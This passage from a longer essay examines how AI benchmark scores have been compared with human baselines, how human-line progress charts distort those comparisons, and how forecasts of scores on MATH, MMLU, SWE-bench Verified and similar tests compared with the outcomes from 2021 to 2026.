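GLUE, a benchmark from 2018, averages scores on nine tests of English comprehension. In one, the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in another, whether a film review is favourable. To find out how much room for improvement was left, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave crowd workers brief instructions and 20 examples for each task. The workers averaged 87.1, while the best model on 24 May 2019 averaged 83.9.

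"Human vs. Muppet" calls its human figure a conservative estimate because the workers were not experts and had little training. The workers still beat the best model on six of the nine tasks. But model scores had risen from 70.0 to 83.9 in about a year, and at that pace models would close the remaining 3.2-point gap in roughly 12 weeks. They closed it sooner, with XLNet averaging 88.4 in June and RoBERTa 88.5 in July.

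By then a harder successor to GLUE was ready. *SuperGLUE* (2019) based its human baseline on crowd workers, who first completed a training round in which they checked their answers against the key. Only workers who scored at or above the median went on to the test, and *SuperGLUE* used the majority vote of five workers on each question. The human average was 89.8. In January 2021, 20 months after the benchmark's release, Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3.

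Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, argue that such results don't justify the word "superhuman". They object that people and models often did not answer the same questions. In a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another, the human score came from 100 randomly chosen test items, while models answered the whole test. A score of 90% on 100 items has a 95% confidence interval of about six points either way. If all eight scored tasks in SuperGLUE had used samples of that size, the interval for the average would still be about two points either way, four times DeBERTa's lead.

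Another objection is that badly paid annotators have a reason to hurry, so their scores may reflect their pay as much as the difficulty of the questions. This objection applies to some scores more than others. *SuperGLUE* reports an average rate of $23.75 an hour for the human scores it collected itself, but it took the human scores for four tasks from earlier papers.

Tedeschi's group also points to errors in the answer keys. These can favour models over people, because a model trained on many examples with the same labelling mistake may have learned to reproduce it, while a person who answers correctly is marked wrong.

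The majority vote of five favoured the people, because it usually beats a typical single worker. One person would probably score below 89.8. But the workers on GLUE learned each task from only 20 examples, while most models learned from thousands. BERT did much worse when Nangia and Bowman restricted it to small training sets, and they concluded that learning from few examples remained a challenge.

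The claim that models outscored people on the tests has held up best. Models scored higher than briefly trained or selected crowd workers, first on GLUE and then on SuperGLUE. These scores don't establish whether the models understood English as well as those workers, because a model can score well by exploiting accidental patterns. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which describes GLUE as effectively solved within about two years, warns that networks trained towards a fixed benchmark tend to find such brittle shortcuts.

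### Unequal conditions and later progress

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that comparisons of this kind need a distinction from psychology, between what a person or system does on a test and the capacity behind it. Someone can have an ability and still fail to show it because of an incidental limit, such as poor memory for the instructions. If two test-takers work under different limits, their scores may differ because of those limits, or match despite a difference in ability.

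In about a quarter of his errors, Karpathy didn't realise that the right category was available. Those were failures to remember a list of 1,000 names, which a program has built into its output. Counting them against human vision would understate what he could see.

The argument also applies when machines fail, since a failure may not show a lack of ability. A network may miss a thin object in a photograph because it received a small, cropped version, and a speech system trained on conversations between strangers may fail on conversations between family members because it wasn't given suitable recordings. Firestone recommends making the conditions as similar as possible before drawing conclusions about ability. Researchers can give people and programs the same clip, as Microsoft did, but they can't match them on experience, because the people have heard English all their lives.

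In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner accuses critics of the opposite bias, "anthropofabulation", which means judging machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Some of the re-examinations are open to that charge because they used unusually strong human baselines, such as people who had studied dog breeds for two months or four transcribers per call. A model that falls short of these baselines may still outperform nearly everyone else. The translation case is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the professional translations were ordinary work with known faults.

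Later progress also counts in favour of those who made the claims. The error rate in the ImageNet contest fell to 2.25% by 2017, less than half Karpathy's rate, and by 2022 models had overtaken the best of Shankar's labellers on the original photographs. Speech systems matched IBM's Switchboard baseline within a year. The flaws in the human baselines were therefore poor evidence that machines were far from human accuracy on these tests.

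The claims were often wrong about when machines matched humans and how broadly. On Switchboard, changing the human baseline moved the date of parity by ten months. On ImageNet, a new scoring rule and better-trained people moved it by at least five years, so even a well-fitted trend line could not have given a single correct date. The headlines were about vision, speech and translation, but the claims covered only classifying images into a thousand fixed categories, transcribing calls between strangers and translating isolated sentences of news. Later charts that compared these results with a single line for human performance kept the original baselines and left out most of those conditions.

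## Charts that put many benchmarks on one human line, 2017 to 2026

A widely copied chart of AI progress plots a separate curve for each of several benchmarks. All the curves rise towards a horizontal line marked "human", and most cross it. The chart grew out of two projects in 2017 that collected scores from across the research literature.

### From separate graphs to one line

In June 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, launched a project to measure the "ratio of hype to real progress" in AI (Peter Eckersley, *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*). In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) divided the field into problems such as image classification, attached benchmarks to each and listed the scores by date. They tagged some problems by whether most people, only the best people or nobody could solve them. They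 called human performance "a very arbitrary standard, but one we're familiar with".

Each benchmark in EFF's collection had its own graph and units. Data Skeptic's *Progress in AI* recommended the collection to anyone who wanted to forecast AI trends, but EFF worked on it only during 2017 and has since marked the page as archived.

*The 2017 AI Index Report* (Stanford HAI, 2017), the first AI Index, drew on EFF's data and also compared each test with its own human score. Tech Monitor reported that models' accuracy at finding answers in a document had risen from 60% to nearly 80% by November 2017, compared with 82% for people. Yoav Shoham, who led the project, told Stanford News (2017) that computers still lacked the common sense of a five-year-old.

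Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, set the first result on each benchmark at −1 and human performance at 0, so that one graph could show curves for handwritten digits, telephone speech and reading comprehension. In *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), a blog post from the company Contextual AI, Kiela and three co-authors called that graph "hopelessly outdated", added newer language-model tests and explained the calculation.

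Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) reuses the 2023 data, multiplies the scale by 100 and names the twelve curves after abilities instead of tests. HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a short scenario, became "predictive reasoning", and Switchboard became "speech recognition". The new names are easier to read, but they present a score on one test as a measure of a whole ability. Switchboard, for example, covers only telephone calls between strangers. In November 2026 the page still listed April 2024 as its last update and 13 December as the expected date of the next.

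Governments received a version of the chart in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim report by 75 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This version combined six of the older curves with four harder tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) kept the chart but warned that it is often unclear how benchmark results translate into real-world performance. The corresponding figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* plots scores on four benchmarks, and its caption mentions no human baseline.

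The AI Index still publishes a human-line chart. The version in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers eleven benchmarks and runs to 2025, but it uses a different scale, showing the best model's score each year as a percentage of the human baseline.

### How the human line changes the result

Our World in Data's scale follows this formula, provided that the first AI system scored below people:

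value = 100 × (score − human) / (human − first AI score)

The chart puts the first system at −100 and human performance at 0, so −50 means models have closed half of the original gap. If a benchmark reports error rates, the forecaster first converts them to accuracy.

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from chemistry to law, has a chance score of 25%. Suppose that the first AI score was 25% and that a later model scores 86.4%, about what the original GPT-4 obtained in 2023. The exam has two published human figures, an estimate of 89.8% for experts and a score of 34.5% for crowd workers. With experts as the human line, the model's value is

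100 × (86.4 − 89.8) / (89.8 − 25) = −5

With crowd workers, it is

100 × (86.4 − 34.5) / (34.5 − 25) = +546

The same model on the same exam scores just below the human line if experts set it, but if crowd workers set it, the model's lead over them is more than five times their lead over chance. Most of the difference comes from the denominator, which is the human score minus chance. Crowd workers scored only 9.5 points above chance, so each percentage point moves the curve by 10.5 units, compared with 1.5 units when experts set the line.

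| Human line | First AI score | Value of 86.4% | Value of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 89.8% | 25% | −5 | +16 |
| Experts, 89.8% | 45% | −8 | +23 |
| Crowd workers, 34.5% | 25% | +546 | +689 |

Even a perfect score cannot be far above the expert line, however capable the model is. When curves on a chart flatten soon after crossing that line, it may be only because scores are near the test's maximum.

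The starting point matters less in this example, but it can also cause problems. Contextual AI's version starts each curve at the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark, rather than at the chance score. If that result had been 45% on MMLU, the first model would already have beaten the crowd workers, and the formula above would turn the curve upside down, giving the later model −494. The 2023 version prevents this by dividing by the absolute value of the gap. The curve would then start at +100 and rise to +494 without crossing the human line.

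The AI Index's scale needs no starting point, but its results depend just as much on which people set the human baseline. A score of 86.4% on MMLU is 96% of the expert figure and 250% of the crowd workers' figure. Blind guessing would score 28% of the expert figure, which could be mistaken for modest knowledge.

Percentages of a baseline are also easy to mistake for raw scores. Stanford HAI reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. The same chapter gives raw scores of about 77% for leading models in autumn 2025, so the larger figure is presumably a share of the human baseline. A reader who took it for the raw score would think models had almost no room left to improve on the benchmark.

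### What the crossings support

The chart's best-supported lesson is that models overtook people on newer benchmarks sooner after their release. Kiela and colleagues wrote that this had once taken decades and now took a few years. The table includes four tests whose human baselines had already been disputed and adds two later tests, using the *International AI Safety Report*'s dates for when models matched people.

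| Benchmark | Released | Parity | Time taken | Reference group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 2000 | 2017 | 17 years | Best of three transcribers |
| ImageNet | 2010 | 2015 | 5 years | One trained annotator |
| GLUE | 2018 | 2019 | about 1 year | Briefly trained crowd workers |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | 2021 | 20 months | Selected crowd workers, by majority vote |
| MATH, competition problems | 2021 | 2024 | 3 years | A mathematics olympiad gold medallist |
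| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 2023 | 2024 | about 1 year | PhD holders in each field |

The times for the first two tests differ greatly from those for the other four, but among those four, all released since 2018, the times do not keep getting shorter. Contextual AI says that SuperGLUE saturated even faster than GLUE, but models took longer to pass the human score on SuperGLUE. The human reference groups also became stronger, which would hide some acceleration. For example, models would probably have passed a crowd-worker baseline on MATH well before 2024.

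Even where the dates are sound, readers can't use the curves' slopes to compare rates of progress. Every curve rises 100 units from its first system to the human line, so its average slope is 100 divided by the time taken. GLUE's curve is steep partly because models started at about 70, close to the human average of 87.1, so one point on the test moved the curve by nearly 6 units. On MMLU, where the curve starts at chance and the human line is the expert score, one point moves it by 1.5 units.

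The slope also depends on how researchers run the test. Early models learned each benchmark from its own training examples, whereas newer language models often see only a few examples or none. Contextual AI attributes the slightly gentler curves of some recent benchmarks to this change, so part of the apparent slowdown comes from harder test conditions.

Saturation also makes a curve unreliable to extend. In the table of MNIST results compiled by Eckersley and Nasser, the error rate on handwritten digits reached 0.21% in June 2013, or 21 of the 10,000 test images. No entry from the next two years improved on it. Over roughly the same period, the winning error on ImageNet fell from 11.7% to 3.6%. The MNIST curve had stopped recording progress in machine vision, and a forecaster who extended it would have predicted a standstill.

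Curves can also stay flat and then jump. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) distinguishes benchmarks where scores grew continuously, such as ImageNet, from those where progress stopped early and those where scores jumped after a long stagnation. The flat part of the curve looks much the same in the last two groups, so a forecaster cannot tell from the scores alone whether to expect a jump.

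### Which benchmarks get onto the chart

These charts include only benchmarks that have a human baseline and a series of published results, so their curves are not a random sample of what people can do. Developers mostly publish results on tests that are popular and separate their models, and they have little reason to keep reporting a test on which every model scores near zero. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found 190 benchmarks in 61 documents, whereas the charts by Our World in Data, the AI Index and Bengio's group show ten to twelve each.

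The chart tends to omit tests that models still fail, which makes human-level performance look more general than it is. Stanford HAI reports elsewhere in its 2026 chapter that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. On the AI Index's scale that would be 56%, far below the human line. The chart's eleven curves include neither clock reading nor housework, where robots succeed at only 12% of real tasks. They do include computer use and software repair, where models remained below the human baseline in 2025.

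Benchmark designers sometimes choose tasks because models do badly on them. BIG-Bench Hard, one of the tests in Our World in Data's chart, consists of tasks on which earlier language models had done worse than people, so its curve starts artificially low. Some of those models probably failed because of an unlucky sample or a badly worded prompt, so later scores would have risen somewhat even if the models had not improved.

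Researchers also build new benchmarks when models do very well on the accepted ones, a cycle described in *Dynatask* (2022), a follow-up to the Dynabench project. They look for questions that models can't yet answer, so each new curve starts well below the human line, and a reader sees a series of rapid climbs.

### The makers' case for changing tests

Scientists and journalists used the 2021 figure as a quick way to show that AI progress was accelerating. Kiela and colleagues had drawn it to make a point about measurement. They argued that models could beat the human score on a benchmark and still fail simple examples written to expose their weaknesses, because fixed tests contain accidental patterns that models can exploit. They proposed Dynabench, a website for building tests that change as models improve.

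On Dynabench, a person writes an example meant to fool a current model, such as a sentence that follows from a given passage but that the model will label a contradiction. Other people check that the intended answer is right. Researchers use the examples to test models and to train stronger ones, which people then try to fool in the next round.

An earlier dataset built this way partly supports the argument. Models that scored above 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another scored no more than 50% on the dataset's second and third rounds, where guessing would give about 33%. The comparison exaggerates the weakness, since the writers were looking for sentences that similar models got wrong. But GPT-3, which was not one of the targets, also scored barely above chance when given only a few examples.

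Kiela and colleagues put the cost of a validated example collected with this method at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for the two standard tests. They expected the cost to rise as models became harder to fool, but said such tests might also last longer. Meta transferred the platform to MLCommons, an engineering consortium, in 2022. In 2023, Contextual AI said the datasets were still far from solved.

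The remedy of changing the test each round makes forecasting harder, because scores from different rounds are not comparable and there is no single curve to extend. Kiela's team thought this was probably the main obstacle to adoption. They pointed out that translation researchers already cope with a new test set in each contest, and recommended running models on all earlier rounds as well as on good fixed tests. That would provide comparable scores over time, though the older rounds would eventually saturate like any other benchmark.

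The effort needed to fool a model could be a separate measure. In the later rounds of the earlier dataset, fewer than one in ten attempts by crowd workers produced a confirmed error. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to succeed much more often, so this measure also depends on the reference group.

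## Forecasts of scores on expert-level exams and how they came out, 2021 to 2026

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest to predict AI progress. Forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025. Tournaments, surveys and statistical models have since produced many more forecasts, and enough have resolved to show how people tend to misjudge benchmark scores.

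### The human figures for MMLU and MATH

Steinhardt had helped to build two of the four benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. MMLU takes its multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. MATH uses problems from school mathematics contests and gives no answer choices, so guessing earns almost nothing.

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" estimates an expert score of 89.8% on its benchmark, MMLU, without having tested experts. Where an exam body published statistics, the paper uses real candidates' 95th-percentile score, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing exams, and for the other exams it uses an educated guess. The figure therefore describes a strong candidate in each subject, and no single person is likely to reach it across medicine, law and physics.

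MATH has two widely quoted human scores, each from one person. A doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Each had an hour to solve 20 problems without a calculator. The medallist got 18 of the 20 right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 97%.

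### The 2021 contest

Steinhardt ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The 60 to 70 participants gave a probability distribution for each score and competed for a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. The other two benchmarks were Something Something v2, which tests whether a model can recognize what is happening in short videos, and a version of the CIFAR-10 image recognition test in which the photographs had small alterations designed to mislead the model.

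The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Models reached 50.3% in June 2022, almost the score predicted for three years later. On MMLU, models reached 67.5%, compared with a forecast of 57.1%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters came much closer on the videos, where they predicted 73.0% and models scored 75.3%. On the altered photographs, they predicted 70.4% and models scored 66.6%.

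The MATH record came from Minerva, a model Google announced on the day the forecasts resolved. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, puts the previous record at 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost six points too high if Google had waited a day. Benchmark records often jump like this, so the error in a forecast for a single date depends partly on when companies publish results. The forecasters' more serious mistake was giving almost no probability to a score near 50%.

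Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The average payout was only about $80 per person per benchmark, and Hypermind's software limited how widely people could spread their probabilities. But Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought the MATH result would very likely have exceeded his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the 2026 score, using software that allowed any distribution. The June 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

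He concluded that progress had been surprising, and that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. His evidence for the second claim was thin, because it came from informal conversations and his own earlier expectations. One reader replied that forecasters should have been less certain from the start, since researchers had tried few models on MATH. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of release.

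### The second year

In July 2022, after Minerva, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, was slightly below his median forecast, at the 41st percentile of his distribution. The MMLU result was slightly above his median, at the 66th percentile.

The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. For MATH, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a median forecast of 76.3%, with the middle half of the distribution between 70.7% and 79.5%. The result was just below that range. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their median was 72.5% in July 2022, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would give 74.2%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% the following spring.

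Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had correctly expected gains from larger models and better step-by-step reasoning. But he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data, and that the next record-holder might train on less mathematical text than Minerva (it used 1.5 billion tokens, or word fragments, against Minerva's 26 billion). The first omission would make a forecast too low and the second too high, so they may have partly cancelled out.

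The MATH question excluded calculators, to match the conditions under which people had taken the test. Shortly after the June deadline, researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs, 15 points above the score used to resolve the question. Forecasts of MATH scores are therefore comparable only if they allow the same tools.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

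A larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI or other fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports the probability each group gave to what later happened.

The superforecasters gave the outcome on MATH a 9.3% chance, and the domain experts gave it 21.4%. The figures were 7.2% and 25% for MMLU, and 20.1% and 43.5% for QuALITY, a test of questions about long texts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The superforecasters were further off on all four outcomes, but this is weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because all four results reflect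 the same rapid improvement in language models.

Knowledge of recent results may explain part of the difference. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, which came out close to the deadline, and says the experts may have known about it. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final stage.

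### Statistical methods

The contestants could reason however they liked, whereas statistical forecasters commit to a formula, which they can test on older data before relying on it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six such methods and builds on two earlier approaches.

David Owen predicted scores from training compute in 2024. Raw compute is a poor guide because developers often train a small model on far more data than would be efficient, to make it cheaper to run. Owen therefore adjusts for this, using a scaling law for the model's error in predicting text:

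L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), D is the amount of training data, and the other symbols on the right are constants fitted to earlier models. Owen finds the least compute that could have produced the same L and relates benchmark scores to it. This worked for the average over BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, but not for individual tasks. A sudden gain on one task hardly changes the average, so predicting the average is little help in forecasting a single benchmark.

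Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, also in 2024, looked for a few factors shared by many benchmarks. They applied principal component analysis to a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The method finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then a second sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first of these sums, called components, explained about 80% of the variation, and the team used the first three. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict the score on a given benchmark from those three components.

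Ruan's method needs a separate fit for each family of related models to predict scores from compute, so researchers must first test a new family on several benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues add that such a fit would underestimate future scores because it leaves out improvements in algorithms between families. They use release date as an input instead, since it reflects both better algorithms and more compute.

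Two of their six methods go straight from compute or release date to the score. The other four first predict an intermediate measure of general ability. The version that starts from the date has two equations:

ability = c × date + d

score = σ(e × ability + f)

Here c to f are fitted constants, and σ is again the logistic function. The researchers fit the first equation only to models that were the best available at their release, and the second to all models. As in Ho and colleagues' model, the log-odds of the score then rise in a straight line over time, which the direct method from date to score also assumes. Estimating ability first can still improve a forecast, because the scores of weaker models help to establish how ability relates to the score.

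The two intermediate measures were Ruan's first component and the Chatbot Arena rating. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The site calculates Elo ratings, like those used in chess, from these choices.

For the backtest, Pimpale's team sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They predicted the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting every method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points for the best models on six benchmarks.

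| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The first component did best, but the researchers chose the Arena rating because nearly every leading model had one. Few models were the best of their time, so the error figures are uncertain. Some test periods lasted only two months, while the later forecasts were for almost a year ahead.

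The forecasts were for AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, Pimpale's team predicted that in January 2026 a simple agent would score 54% and the best agent 87%. The large gap comes from the software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in the team's simple set-up and 62.2% in the best public one.

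### How the forecasts for 2025 came out

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted scores for the end of 2025. The survey's results can also be used to check Pimpale's forecasts, which cover three of the same benchmarks and have nearly the same target date.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, below the survey's median forecast of 88%, so both groups were somewhat too optimistic about the best agents. The 54% forecast is harder to judge because it was for a simple agent limited to 50 messages, and the record score is weak evidence of how such an agent would do.

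Faults in the benchmark may partly explain why the forecasts were too high. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed, and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, below both forecasts. Epoch had doubted that faults were holding scores near 80%, but it relied on earlier estimates that 5–10% of problems were faulty. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. Given these findings, neither the forecasts nor the actual scores are a good guide to how well agents repair unfamiliar software.

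Both forecasts for Cybench, a set of tasks from professional security competitions, were too low. The survey's median forecast was 62% and Pimpale's forecast for the best agents was 66%, but the best score was 82%. Some survey respondents had thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because they might draw scrutiny.

RE-Bench has seven machine-learning engineering problems, scored so that 0 is the starting code's performance and 1 is the human experts'. The survey's median forecast of 1.1 almost matched the best result of 1.13, which is Gemini 3 Pro's score on only five of the seven problems. Pimpale's forecast of 0.73 was far too low. The researchers had warned that it might be, because their data came from agents that nobody had tried hard to improve. They expected agents to match the experts around December 2026, at least a year later than it happened, although their 95% interval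 of August 2025 to May 2033 included the actual date.

The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was also close to the result, at 40% compared with 40.7%, partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. While people were still responding, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had raised the record from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that o3 had immediately passed the score that earlier respondents expected for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it.

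The later respondents had also started from a high score. OpenAI's own test gave o3 about 24%, but the highest score in Epoch's tests, which were the kind used to resolve the question, was 18.7%. Epoch's reviewer had thought 75% was a reasonable forecast, because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level and he expected models to solve most of those. In practice, a problem's level did not predict well whether models could solve it.

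Respondents could add 80% intervals to their forecasts. Across the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of the intervals contained the result, with an average of 81%, close to the ideal 80%. The same people were much less accurate about AI companies' revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, roughly half the actual $30.4 billion.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

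The Forecasting Research Institute began asking a standing panel of experts about AI in 2025. In the first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

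Many of the panel's questions have distant dates, but the question of when AI will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench may already have an answer. ForecastBench tests how well AI systems predict future events, and compares them with superforecasters who answered its questions in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the panel's forecasts from 2026. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

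In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several systems, led by one from Cassi AI, as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If that is correct, even the most optimistic group may have set its date too late. But the panel predicted when AI would beat the baseline, which requires more than being indistinguishable from it. The test may also have missed a real difference, as with Microsoft's 2018 translation claim.

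Entries in the ForecastBench tournament can combine several models and search for news. On questions taken from prediction markets, they also receive the market's current forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, so part of their accuracy may come from human traders.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the old human baseline and says that language models have not matched superforecasters in the company's own client work, which is a small sample. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. It also cites a more independent comparison, the quarterly contests on Metaculus, where professional forecasters have beaten AI systems every time.

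Trend lines gave a much wider range of dates than the panel did, with three lines on one benchmark spanning nine years. In June 2025, the post *Forecasting AI Forecasting* extended a line through ForecastBench scores by model release date, which reached the superforecasters' score in December 2028. A second line, fitted only to questions that had already resolved, reached it in May 2034. Each of these lines used only three data points, and the post warned that the dates would be wildly off. ForecastBench's creators had instead fitted a line to training compute, and estimated that models would match superforecasters at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 3 had used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ in February 2025, and the largest training runs were growing 4.9-fold a year, which gives a date of about May 2025. The post's own judgement, which also allowed for better software around the models, was mid-2026.

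### The record so far

The table includes forecasts of benchmark scores and related milestones. "Too low" means AI did better than predicted or reached the milestone earlier.

| Forecaster | Benchmark and date | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| Hypermind | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
| Hypermind | Something Something v2, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Too low |
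| Hypermind | Altered CIFAR-10, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too high |
| Hypermind | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | Too low |
| Metaculus crowd | MATH, June 2023 | 76.3% | 69.6% | Too high |
| Steinhardt | MATH, June 2023 | Result at his 41st percentile | 69.6% | Slightly too high |
| Steinhardt | MMLU, June 2023 | Result at his 66th percentile | 86.4% | Slightly too low |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
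| AI Digest survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Slightly too low |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Slightly too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Cybench, January 2026 | 66% | 82% | Too low |
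| Pimpale and colleagues | RE-Bench, January 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 | Too low |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts | MATH, 2024 | 9.3% and 21.4% chance | Happened | Too low |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts | MMLU, 2024 | 7.2% and 25% chance | Happened | Too low |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts | QuALITY, 2024 | 20.1% and 43.5% chance | Happened | Too low |
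| 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% and 8.6% chance | Happened | Too low |
| 2026 panel, superforecasters and experts | AI beats ForecastBench baseline | 2028 and 2030 | Parity likely by July 2026 | Probably too low |

The outcomes for Pimpale's forecasts are the records at the end of December 2025.

### Is underestimation the rule?

Of the 16 forecasts of scores, 11 were too low and five were too high. If each had been equally likely to miss in either direction, 11 or more would still be too low about one time in ten. Several of the forecasts also concern the same benchmark. For both reasons, the count is weak evidence of a general bias.

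The sizes of the errors look more one-sided. Six forecasts were more than ten percentage points too low, and none was more than about seven points too high. Part of that difference comes from the benchmarks' low starting scores. The record on MATH started at 6.9%, and a record cannot fall, so a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. Even unbiased forecasters would be expected to make some large underestimates on such a test, though they would be too low only about half the time.

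The probabilities that forecasters assigned are stronger evidence of bias. Hypermind's forecasters thought the scores that models reached on MATH and MMLU in 2022 were very unlikely, and they were just as wrong about MMLU a year later. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament made similar errors. Nearly all of these forecasts date from 2021 and 2022, before most people had seen what large language models could do. The 2025 survey shows no comparable pattern, except on Cybench and, to a lesser extent, OSWorld.

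Its respondents were an unusual group, though. Most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. A more sceptical sample might well have predicted lower scores. But respondents who expected such machines later did slightly better on the benchmark questions, by a margin that could easily be chance. Someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still think that test scores are weak evidence of whether machines can replace workers.

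The choice of questions also affects how forecasts turn out. Organisers tend to ask about new, difficult benchmarks that people in the field are discussing, and developers often work hardest on the same ones. Several survey respondents gave this as a reason to expect fast progress on SWE-bench Verified. Progress was slower than predicted on the altered photographs in Steinhardt's contest, which tested robustness to deliberate interference. This is only one case, but a contest with more such questions might have produced more forecasts that were too high.

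Some predictions outside benchmarks have overestimated progress. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI reasoning model solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, which did not happen. It rates as mostly false Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts greatly overestimated progress in green technology. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

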